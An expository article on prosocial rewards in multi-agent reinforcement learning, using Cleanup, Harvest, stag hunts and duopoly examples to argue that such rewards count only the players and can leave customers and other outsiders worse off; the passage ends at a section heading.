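# Prosocial rewards for learning agents and the people those rewards leave out

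## Learning agents, social dilemmas and who is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several of these programs, called agents, learn in the same environment, usually each with its own reward. They often end up with less reward than if they had cooperated, because an action that raises one agent's reward can lower the others' rewards by more.

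One remedy is to add a term to each agent's reward that responds to the other agents' payoffs. The best-known of these prosocial rewards are inequity aversion (a penalty for earning more or less than the others), social value orientation (a preferred balance between one's own payoff and theirs) and shared reward (a portion of the group's total). Researchers developed them mostly in games where the agents' actions affect only the agents. Software that sets prices or divides up a resource also affects other people. If two pricing agents learn to compete less with each other, their rewards still count what customers pay only as income.

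### Several agents learning at once

The usual formal description is a Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a set of states (the situations the environment can be in), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate payoff function for each agent. At every step, each agent observes some or all of the state, picks an action and receives a payoff. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's payoffs at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

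For each agent, the other agents are part of the environment, and they are learning too. An action that earned a high reward early in training may no longer do so once the others have adjusted to it. Under certain conditions, a single learner in a fixed environment is guaranteed to find the best policy, but several independent learners generally have no such guarantee. They can settle into an outcome even when all of them would gain by changing their behavior together.

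How bad this gets depends on the agents' payoffs. If all agents have the same payoff function, they are a team, and their only problem is coordination. If one agent's gain is always another's loss, they have no reason to cooperate. Prosocial rewards are meant for the many cases in between, called mixed-motive games, and above all for social dilemmas.

### A social dilemma in four cells

In a social dilemma each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example has two agents with two actions each. In every cell below, the row agent's payoff comes first.

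| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields one point more than cooperating whatever the other agent does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two agents that consider only their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Du and colleagues give the exact conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection, more than cooperating alone, and more than the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited (here 3 against 2). Agents must also have at least one reason to defect, either greed, where defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it, or fear, where defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it. The game in this table is a prisoner's dilemma, which has both.

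Cooperating in a real dilemma is rarely a single choice. An agent has to learn a course of behaviour that amounts to cooperation, and the losses from defecting may come much later than the gains. Two video-game environments from DeepMind, Cleanup and Harvest, have become standard tests for this. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put five agents on a grid where the only source of reward is apples, worth 1 each. In Cleanup, the apples depend on a river that fills with waste, and some agent has to leave the orchard to clean it, for no direct reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area that the agents strip bare never recovers.

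Nobody can write down a payoff table for games like these, so Hughes and colleagues estimated one. They forced some agents to defect in Cleanup by removing their ability to clean, and forced some to cooperate in Harvest by stopping them from picking in sparse areas. They then plotted average payoffs against the number of cooperators, and the curves had the shape of a social dilemma in both games.

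### The payoff and the shaped reward

The payoff from the environment, such as apples, points or profit, is easy to confuse with the shaped reward, which the agent learns to maximise. The shaped reward equals that payoff plus any terms the designer has added. Hughes and colleagues call it the "subjective reward".

Suppose the designer of the four-cell game adds half of the other agent's payoff to each agent's reward. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and defecting yields 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting yields 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Cooperating is now the better action whatever the other agent does. When both agents cooperate, each still gets a payoff of 3 from the game, and an observer should use that payoff, not the modified reward of 4.5, to judge whether the change helped.

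Du and colleagues reserve the name "intrinsic motivation" for terms added to an agent's reward that use only the environment payoffs of other agents. Most of the prosocial rewards in their review are of this type. These terms leave out anyone who has no payoff function in the game, however much the agents' actions affect that person.

### Insiders, outsiders and what collective return adds up

*Insiders* are the agents whose payoffs are included in the shaped rewards. *Outsiders* are people or agents whom the insiders' actions affect but whose payoffs are not included in any insider's reward. Most outsiders are people who are not in the game, such as customers or neighbours, but players can be outsiders too. Du and colleagues describe a method whose added term covers only the agents currently in view, so a player out of view is temporarily an outsider.

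An *externality* is an effect of an action on someone whose payoff the actor does not count. This definition is wider than the usual one in economics, which normally covers only effects that market transactions do not reflect, such as smoke from a factory. It also includes the buyer's loss when a seller who counts only profit raises a price, even though the price rise is part of a market transaction.

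Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) open *LOPT* with the example of the factory, and they bring externalities into multi-agent learning in order to tax them. They first define social welfare as the firms' profits plus a term for each firm's effects outside the market, which includes the effects on people who breathe the smoke. When they apply the idea to learning agents, the extra term stands for one agent's influence on the other agents in the game. The other agents' rewards already contain that influence, and social welfare becomes the sum of the N agents' rewards, which leaves out the people who breathe the smoke.

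That sum, called the *collective return*, is the field's standard measure. It adds or averages the payoffs of all agents in the game. Du and colleagues found that it is important in all the methods they reviewed for mixed-motive games. Many papers also report other measures, among them equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality) and sustainability (how late in the episode the rewards arrive on average). These also use only the players' payoffs.

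Measuring success by collective return does no harm in Cleanup and Harvest, because nobody besides the agents owns the apples or lives nearby, so collective return is everyone's return. But if there were a village downstream of the river in Cleanup, and cleaning washed the waste towards it, collective return would not change. A group of agents that cleaned diligently would still count as a full success.

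### Two sellers and their customers

A market with two sellers gives a numerical example of the problem. Both make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. The buyers are the outsiders, and their stake is *consumer surplus*, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. *General negotiating themes*, a trade glossary from the Organization of American States, gives this as the practical measure of consumer welfare. With this demand, consumer surplus equals half the square of total output.

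How selfish sellers behave depends on what the model lets them choose. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. Each seller limits its output somewhat because producing more lowers the price of everything it sells, but it ignores the loss that the lower price causes its rival. The price therefore settles above cost but below what a monopolist would charge.

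In the price-setting model named after Joseph Bertrand, two sellers each post a price and buyers go to the cheaper one. If their goods are identical and their costs are equal, each seller gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to cost, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission.

When sellers set quantities, a seller that produces q₁ while its rival produces q₂ earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. Its best choice is q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. Both sellers are at their best choice only when each produces 30, at which point the price is 40 and each earns 900. If they maximised their joint profit instead, they would produce 45 in total and sell at 55. The table shows both outcomes alongside a market where price equals cost.

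| | Total output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Profit plus surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| Selfish quantity-setters | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Joint profit | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.50 | 3,037.50 |

When the sellers move from the selfish outcome to joint profit, they gain 225 between them and consumers lose 787.50. Of the consumers' loss, 675 is a *transfer* to the sellers, because buyers of the 45 units that still sell pay 15 more for each. The remaining 112.50 is the benefit buyers used to get from 15 units that are no longer made. The sellers also lose a margin of 30 on each of those 15 units, or 450, so the extra 675 leaves them only 225 better off. The 112.50 and the 450 together make a *net loss* of 562.50, which no one receives. The transfer doesn't matter to someone indifferent to whether buyers or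 sellers hold the money, but the net loss is a loss on any accounting that gives both sides equal weight.

Consider only the sellers in the same market, and let each produce either 22.5 units, which is half the output that maximizes their joint profit, or 30. If both produce 22.5, each earns 1,012.50. If both produce 30, each earns 900. If they differ, the larger producer earns 1,125 and the smaller 843.75. These payoffs meet all of Du and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, with both greed and fear present. For the sellers, restricting output is cooperation, and a prosocial reward that led them to it would solve the dilemma. Their collective return would rise by 12.5%, split equally between them, while consumer surplus would fall by 44%.

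Hua and colleagues measure externality as the total reward lost when one agent departs from the jointly best plan and the others keep to it. If the sellers were the only agents in the game, this measure would also have the wrong sign here. A seller that increases its output from 22.5 units to 30 lowers joint profit by 56.25, which the formula records as a harm, but the same move lowers the price from 55 to 47.50 and leaves consumers about 366 better off.

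Economists are familiar with cooperation that harms outsiders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls markets the quintessential case of collusion in mixed-motive settings, since their efficiency comes from competition. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) likewise treats collusion as cooperation that is itself socially undesirable, because it comes at the expense of competitors, consumers or society.

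### Selfish sellers are not always competitive sellers

Sellers without prosocial rewards do not always compete, though. In *tacit collusion*, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. This depends on repeated dealings, in which each seller keeps its price up because it expects a cut to bring retaliation, such as a price war. Competition law condemns explicit price-fixing almost everywhere but generally does not treat purely tacit collusion as a violation (OECD background paper, 2012).

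Ivaldi and colleagues work out when such restraint is profitable for two price-setters with identical goods. A seller that keeps to the high price gets half of the collusive profit in every period. A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if the seller values a euro of next period's profit at 50 cents or more today. With three sellers, the threshold rises to about 67 cents. The calculation does not include any concern for the rival. The theory does not predict which of the possible outcomes an industry will reach, so experiments are needed to find out what selfish learning agents do.

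The harm to consumers therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Maximizing joint profit costs them 787.50 if sellers would otherwise have set quantities selfishly, and 3,037.50 if they would otherwise have priced at cost. If selfish sellers had already reached a price of 55 through tacit collusion, it costs consumers nothing more. Does making insiders care about one another reliably leave outsiders worse off, and compared with what?

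## The case for prosocial rewards: inequity aversion, social value orientation and shared reward

Researchers developed prosocial rewards for groups of agents that could all have earned more than they did. They were looking for a small change to the reward that would fix this, and weren't thinking about customers. In the games they chose, the change often works, and in some it works well enough that even a purely selfish owner should want it for their agent.

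### An agent that counts its partner's payoff can earn more

The selfish argument comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. In a stag hunt, two agents each decide whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging pays 1 whatever the other agent does. Hunting together pays 2 each, but the stag gores anyone who turns up alone. Suppose the goring costs 2:

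| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent gains by leaving a joint hunt, so the only obstacle to cooperation in this game is fear that the partner will forage, not greed. An agent whose partner forages does best to forage too, so a pair that has settled on foraging stays there, even though both would earn twice as much by hunting together.

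A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. If p is its estimate of that chance, hunting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) on average, while foraging is worth 1. Two selfish agents that start with estimates of 50% both forage. Each then sees the other forage and lowers its estimate.

An agent with prosocial rewards receives (1 − s) × its own payoff + s × its partner's payoff. (Peysakhovich and Lerer write α for the share s, but papers on inequity aversion use α for envy.) With s at one half, foraging while the partner gets gored gives a reward of −0.5, the average of 1 and −2, instead of 1. Hunting alone also gives −0.5, up from −2. The agent now hunts if p is at least 37.5%, half the old threshold.

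If both agents have this reward and start with estimates of 50%, they hunt immediately and keep hunting. If only one has it, that agent hunts and its selfish partner forages. The partner's estimate then rises, the prosocial agent's estimate falls, and the outcome depends on which estimate crosses its threshold first. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting estimates that lead to the joint hunt grows with either agent's s. Beyond some value of s, which may be as high as 1, the pair ends up hunting together from any starting estimates short of certainty.

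Once two agents are hunting together, even a selfish agent has no reason to leave, so the prosocial agent gives up no payoff in the long run. A designer who controls only one of the two agents, and cares only about that agent's payoff, can therefore still gain by making it prosocial.

In training runs on this game, with s at either 0 or one half, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two, although the joint hunt never became certain. Coordination was harder in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer put five agents on a star-shaped network, in which four agents each play only with the one in the centre. A prosocial agent in the centre greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with each other, one prosocial agent had little effect. They also tested a "weak-link" game, in which five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each agent's effort reduces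 its own reward, and the lowest effort determines the return everyone receives. Even five prosocial agents coordinated badly in this game.

How agents explore also matters. In one of their grid games, picking a young plant gives the picker a reward of 1, and picking a mature one gives each agent 2. A single prosocial agent that waits for plants to mature makes it easy for the other to discover the benefit of waiting. In another game, a moving stag chases whichever agent is closer. An agent exploring at random usually meets the stag alone, gets gored and learns to stay away. This also happens to a single prosocial agent.

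The selfish argument also holds only in stag hunts. In the four-cell prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, any s above one quarter makes cooperating the better action for the prosocial agent, whatever its partner does. A selfish partner will then defect, take 4 and leave the prosocial agent with 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk of exploitation. In a dilemma with greed, the reward protects the group only if someone gives it to every agent.

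### Sharing the whole payoff

In a pair, setting s to one half means maximising the total payoff. The obvious extension to larger groups is to reward every agent with the group's total or average payoff. Du and colleagues call the intermediate versions altruism, where an agent's reward is a weighted average of its own payoff and the group's mean payoff. They argue that harming the group then lowers the agent's own reward too.

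Full sharing removes the conflict between agents but makes learning harder. Suppose five agents eat apples at about the same rate, and each receives the group's average as its reward. An agent's own apple raises its reward by 0.2. The other four agents' apples together raise it by four times as much, whatever the agent did. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls these spurious rewards. They come from teammates' behaviour that the agent often cannot see, so it cannot tell which of its own actions were good.

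Sunehag and colleagues also describe the "lazy agent" problem. If a two-player football team gets a reward for each goal and one player happens to become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots are on average worse for the team. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs. In a simple experiment, they had one central learner control two agents, and it settled on policies in which one agent worked and the other did nothing. Adding agents makes both problems worse because each agent affects a smaller part of the reward and the number of joint actions to explore grows exponentially.

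Their remedy keeps the shared reward but gives each agent its own value estimate, based only on what that agent has seen and done. Training adjusts these estimates until their sum predicts the team's reward. In two-player maze tasks, this method did much better than central control or independent learning.

Hughes and colleagues had more reasons to avoid a group reward. Agents trained on one adapt too closely to their particular teammates. The group's payoffs may also be unavailable, for example because they are private, though in the researchers' own method every agent observes a running record of every other agent's payoffs. Their main objection was that giving everyone the group's reward assumes the answer to their research question, which was how altruism could emerge in individuals.

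### Inequity aversion: one term for envy, one for guilt

The alternative that Hughes and colleagues chose came from economics. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike earning less than others and, to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. For N players with payoffs r₁ to r_N, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

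where both sums run over the other players j. The part with α is the *envy term*, the penalty for earning less than others. The part with β is the *guilt term*, the penalty for earning more. The model explains a good deal of what people do in laboratory games about sharing, trust and public goods, though the evidence that envy outweighs guilt is mixed.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 4 and puts the defector 4 ahead, so guilt reduces its value to 4 − 4β. If β is above one quarter, this is less than the 3 from cooperating. Guilt has no effect when the partner defects. Cooperating then gives 0 instead of 1, and envy subtracts a further 4α. The guilt term therefore turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Envy makes it riskier to be the only cooperator.

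This formula assumes that all payoffs arrive at once. In a game with many steps they don't, and an agent that ate an apple one step ago would look poorer than an agent that is eating one now. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare *smoothed payoffs*, a running total in which older payoffs gradually fade:

eᵢ(t) = d × eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

The decay factor d is the discount factor γ multiplied by a second constant. The shaped reward is the Fehr-Schmidt formula with e in place of r inside the two penalties. The first rᵢ is unchanged, so an agent still gets the full value of an apple when it eats one.

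This example follows five agents through one step. It uses the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, α = 5 and β = 0.05, and a decay factor of 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple. Agent B has eaten an apple on every step for a long time, so its smoothed payoff has levelled off at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. The other four have held back from eating, and their smoothed payoffs are 0. B now eats another apple. Agent A can either do nothing or fine B, which lowers A's reward by 1 and B's by 50.

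| | Payoff | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B eats, no fine | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A does nothing | 0 | 12.50 | 0 | −12.50 |
| A fines B | −1 | 3.75 | 0.49 | −5.24 |

In the last row, B has dropped to −40 and A to −1, so A is 39 ahead of B and 1 behind each of the other three. The fine is a pure loss for A in apples, but it raises A's shaped reward by more than 7. The gain continues on later steps because B has to eat about fifteen more apples before its smoothed payoff returns to zero.

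Guilt works more slowly. If B had skipped its apple, its smoothed payoff would have been 9 and its shaped reward −0.45, so eating was still clearly better on that step. But the guilt term keeps lowering B's reward for as long as B stays ahead. B can shrink its lead by eating less over many steps or by getting apples to the other agents.

### Guilt works in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested both terms in Cleanup and Harvest. The river in Cleanup starts too dirty for apples to grow, so a group that never cleans earns nothing. In Harvest, an apple reappears on an empty spot with a probability of 5% per step if three or more apples are nearby, 0.5% if one is, and zero if none are. Each agent sees only a window around itself and has a fining beam that lowers rewards by the same amounts as in the example above. Selfish agents did badly in both games.

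In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return was high. Cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the guilt penalty because it produces apples for others to eat, and the agents quickly learn that connection by trial and error.

The guilt term only works if most of the group has it. An agent without it can stay in the orchard while the guilty agents clean, and Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". A short derivation in their appendix shows why the number of cooperators matters. Suppose x of the N agents cooperate, and in the short run a defector earns D and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, C. The defector is then ahead of the group's average by (D − C)x/N. Guilt subtracts β times that lead from the defector and nothing from the cooperator, so a cooperator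 does better once βx/N is more than 1. (β here multiplies payoffs in a single step, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05 above, which multiplies payoffs built up over many steps.) If nobody cooperates, everyone earns the same and the guilt penalty is zero. Early learning therefore has to produce several cooperators before guilt can keep them cooperating, and in Cleanup it does.

Envy didn't help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine agents that stay in the orchard, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

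The results in Harvest were the reverse. Guilt in all five agents brought only a small improvement. Cooperation in Harvest means leaving apples alone, and the guilt penalty is a noisy signal for that because it depends on where the apples are, which changes rapidly. Envy brought a much larger improvement, and one envious agent out of five was enough. That agent fined others as soon as they ate too much, and the group learned to harvest sustainably.

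Each fine removed 51 points from the collective return, the value of 51 apples. The groups ate many more apples than selfish groups did but lost much of the benefit to fines. Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" and add that people in laboratory games also destroy a lot of money by punishing each other.

In their most informative experiment, they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, or the envy signal in Harvest, and the benefit disappeared. Selfish agents fail in these games partly because it is hard for a learning algorithm to connect an act with damage that shows up much later. Envy and guilt penalties arrive immediately, so they probably help more by signalling the damage early than by making agents care about each other.

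The envy term can make agents spiteful rather than kind. In small test games, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms with apples and gave one a button. Agents with the guilt term pressed a button that sent their own apples to the other room, though this could only lower their own payoff. Agents with the envy term pressed one that removed the richer agent's apples, though they got none of them. In Harvest, the same tendency led them to punish agents that happened to be ruining the orchard.

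### Social value orientation: two formulas with one name

Social value orientation comes from psychology, where it describes how a person divides resources between themselves and others. If the person's own payoff is on the horizontal axis and the others' payoff on the vertical, every division corresponds to an angle. At 0° the person keeps everything, at 45° both sides get the same, and at 90° the others get everything. The designer of a learning agent picks one of these angles as the agent's target.

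There are two ways to turn the angle into a reward. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty for missing the target:

reward = own payoff − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is the arctangent of the others' mean payoff divided by the agent's own, and w sets how much the penalty matters. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a weighted sum instead:

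reward = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × mean payoff of the others

where θ is the target angle. The formulas differ more than they seem to. Take an agent with a target of 45° and a payoff of 3:

| Mean payoff of the others | Distance from the 45° target | Weighted sum at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27° | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0° | 4.2 |
| 5 | 14° | 5.7 |

With a 45° target, the penalty favours equal shares and lowers the agent's reward when the others earn more than it does. The penalty is also the same whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100, so only the agent's own payoff in the formula separates the two cases. The weighted sum, by contrast, keeps rising with the others' payoff. In the weighted sum, the tangent of the angle is the weight on the others relative to oneself, which is 0 at 0° and 1 at 45°. For two sellers, this relative weight is the weight on rivals (λ) that economists use to work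 out how concern between competitors affects prices.

### Mixed groups against uniform ones

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used Cleanup and a variant of Harvest called HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch never regrows once its last apple is eaten. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target angle, while the targets in a mixed population varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent earns all the reward, to 1, where all agents earn the same.

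| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

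The best result here supports prosocial rewards as strongly as any in the field. In Cleanup, selfish agents ended with a reward slightly below zero, while groups with mixed social value orientations averaging 75° earned a total of 1,939 and shared it quite evenly.

The pure altruists at 90° had the highest return in HarvestPatch, but their equality scores were very low. Each agent aimed for the others to get all the reward, but some agents still had to collect the apples. Most did the prosocial work and a few specialised in collecting. McKee and colleagues see this as a version of the lazy-agent problem, and they warn that collective return "can mask high levels of inequality". They therefore also compared median returns, which were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

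They credit diversity for this, but the mixed groups did best at a mean of 75°, and there was no uniform group at 75° to compare them with. At 45°, the only mean that both types of population had, the mixed groups were a little ahead in HarvestPatch, with a lot of variation between runs, and neither type had any real success in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a higher mean went with a higher median return in both games. A wider spread of angles helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. Much of the advantage may come from a target that is high but not extreme, rather than from diversity.

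McKee and colleagues label 45° "prosocial", yet in HarvestPatch the uniform 45° groups had almost perfectly equal rewards and earned less than half of what the altruists did. This points to a weakness in the formula, whose penalty applies to unequal shares but not to small ones.

McKee and colleagues studied one mixed population per game and found that agents' target angles affected their behavior. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and left for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, such agents were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they kept more distance from each other, which stopped them from stripping one patch after another. Overall, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

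### Strangers and human partners

An agent that cooperates with the partners it trained with may still do badly with new ones. Madhushani and colleagues used prosocial agents to prepare a selfish agent for new partners. They trained agents with social value orientation angles from −15°, which puts a small negative weight on the other player's payoff, to 75°. The agents played two-player grid versions of the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In chicken, each player gains by standing firm, but both do worst if neither gives way. In all three games, agents with different angles behaved differently, while selfish agents trained in the same way behaved much alike.

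They then trained a new selfish agent against each set of partners and tested it on opponents it had not faced before. The scores, which run from 0 for the worst agent in the comparison to 1 for the best, are averaged over the test scenarios.

| Game | Trained against partners with varied angles | Trained against selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
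| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

The gain in the stag hunt is small and based on three training runs. The agent had trained with both hunters and foragers, so it learned to hunt with hunters and forage with foragers. In the prisoner's dilemma, its varied partners either always cooperated or always defected, and the best reply to both is to defect. But an agent that always defects does poorly against strangers who reciprocate cooperation. Varied partners can help when agents must settle on one of several stable outcomes, but they don't always, since chicken is also such a game and they didn't help there.

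"Externality mushrooms" is a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward only the player who eats them, some reward everyone, and some reward only the other players. A fourth kind reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys some of the first kind. Agents with low or negative angles ate more of the first kind and even the destructive ones, while agents with high angles ate more of those that benefit others. The side effects of eating a mushroom fall only on the other four players.

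People respond to these differences too. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins in two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Selfish agents took every coin they could, and their collective return stayed around zero. Agents with a target of 45° learned to avoid coins of the other player's colour, and their return rose.

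Over three studies, 501 people played Coins with such agents for money. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish ones, and those who could compare agents preferred the 45° ones. In the last study, people who saw their partner as warmer were more likely to choose another round with it over playing alone. An agent's perceived warmth and competence together predicted these choices better than the participant's score did. Some participants exploited the generous agents and wrote afterwards that they felt bad about it.

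### Learning how much to share, and cooperating without being told to

The designer has to choose the weights in all of these formulas. Hughes and colleagues searched over α and β, and McKee and colleagues searched over w. The best values differ from game to game, so a designer who doesn't know in advance whether a game is more like Cleanup or Harvest will have trouble choosing them.

Some researchers let the agents find the weights. Du and colleagues describe one method that evolves the envy and guilt weights over many generations of agents. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) summarises another, in which agents learn how to share rewards as they play. The agents adjust their sharing to lower an upper bound on the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the welfare a group could reach through perfect coordination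 to the welfare self-interested agents reach at a stable outcome. Gemp and colleagues report better results "for each agent and the group as a whole" in several social dilemmas. Welfare here again means the players' payoffs, so the two quantity-setting sellers, with a joint profit of 1,800 where 2,025 was possible, have a price of anarchy of 1.125.

More recent work gets cooperation without any prosocial term in the reward. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to maximise only their own payoff over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents were sequence models, the class of network that includes language models, which can adapt to what has happened so far without any change to their weights. Each agent played another learning agent half of the time and a simple fixed strategy, drawn at random, the other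 half. It was not told which opponent it had, so it had to work that out from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues studied the process in three steps. They first trained agents against random fixed strategies, and these agents learned to identify their opponent and switch to the best reply within a single game. That flexibility made them open to extortion, and a second agent, trained against a frozen copy of one of them, learned to steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two of these extorting agents played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating more, and further training reinforced the shift. In the full set-up, the agents ended up cooperating, but they ended up in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or told each agent who its opponent was.

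This is one two-player game with small networks, and none of the agents is a language model. Weis and colleagues argue that the approach should scale to agents built on today's large models, which already adapt in context and train on varied behaviour. If they are right, such agents may not need prosocial terms to cooperate, and leaving those terms out would not guarantee that they compete.

### Everyone on the scoreboard is a player

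The evidence for prosocial rewards consists of measurements of players. Hughes and colleagues report the players' payoffs, the waste they removed from the river, and the points they lost through fining. McKee and colleagues also measure the median player's return and how many last apples players spared. Madhushani and colleagues measure the return of the agent they trained. In Coins, the human whose earnings and opinions are measured is the other player.

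Hughes and colleagues wanted to find out which individual tendencies lead groups of people to cooperate, and then to build agents that have them. Inequity aversion and social value orientation both describe how people treat others who share in the same payoffs, and the rewards researchers built from them also cover only such participants. According to Du and colleagues, much of the field looks for the simplest account of how self-interested agents could come to cooperate. An extra party that cannot act would only complicate such an account. Hughes and colleagues report several measures because, they note, no single number can describe how a group with mixed motives is doing.

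These are good reasons for a study of cooperation within a group, but they don't support conclusions about anyone outside it. Madhushani and colleagues suggest that social value orientation might capture some of what it takes to align agents with human values, because their agents learned to cooperate in every environment they tried, but that cooperation consisted of treating co-players better.

McKee and colleagues come closest to raising the issue. They point out that people's behaviour depends strongly on their ingroup, the group they identify with, and ask what could widen self-interest to include a broader group. Nothing in their own formula does this, because the "others" whose payoffs enter the mean are the agents in the episode, whom the designer chooses before training starts. The formula could include a customer's payoff as easily as a co-player's, provided that somebody can measure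 it and add it.

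## The case that concern among sellers works like a cartel

Economists have long studied competitors that give weight to each other's profits, and in most of their models customers lose. The harm requires only that each seller's objective include its rivals' profits and leave out what buyers lose when prices rise. The sellers don't need a secret agreement or any hostility towards buyers.

### From sympathy to shared shareholders

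The *weight on rivals* (λ) is how much a seller counts each rival's profit relative to its own. At 0 the seller is selfish, and at 1 it maximises the sellers' joint profit. The idea goes back to 1881, when the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth considered two people making a contract who sympathise with each other. Money and Banking's *Common Ownership* quotes a passage in which one of them maximises "P plus λπ", where P is that person's own utility, π is the other's, and λ is "a coefficient of effective sympathy". The two were dealing with each other, so their sympathy covered both sides of the deal.

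Later economists applied the same weight to competitors but not to buyers. In 1973 Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot included it in a model of two sellers and called it a coefficient of cooperation. In 2000 Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop showed how a company could acquire such a weight without any sympathy, because its shareholders also own shares in its rivals. López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, build on O'Brien and Salop's model. Each manager maximises an average of the shareholders' total profits from all their holdings, and shareholders with more control count for more. This is equivalent to maximising the company's own profit plus λ times each rival's.

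Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two competing companies, no other shareholder owns stock in both, and every shareholder's control is proportional to its stake. If a single owner holds the other 90% of each company, that owner dominates and λ is only about 0.01. If 90 owners hold 1% each, λ is 0.1² / (0.1² + 90 × 0.01²), or about 0.53, because no other owner has much influence. This is why economists worry about large investment funds that own a modest share of every company in an industry.

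### What a seller counts when it cuts output

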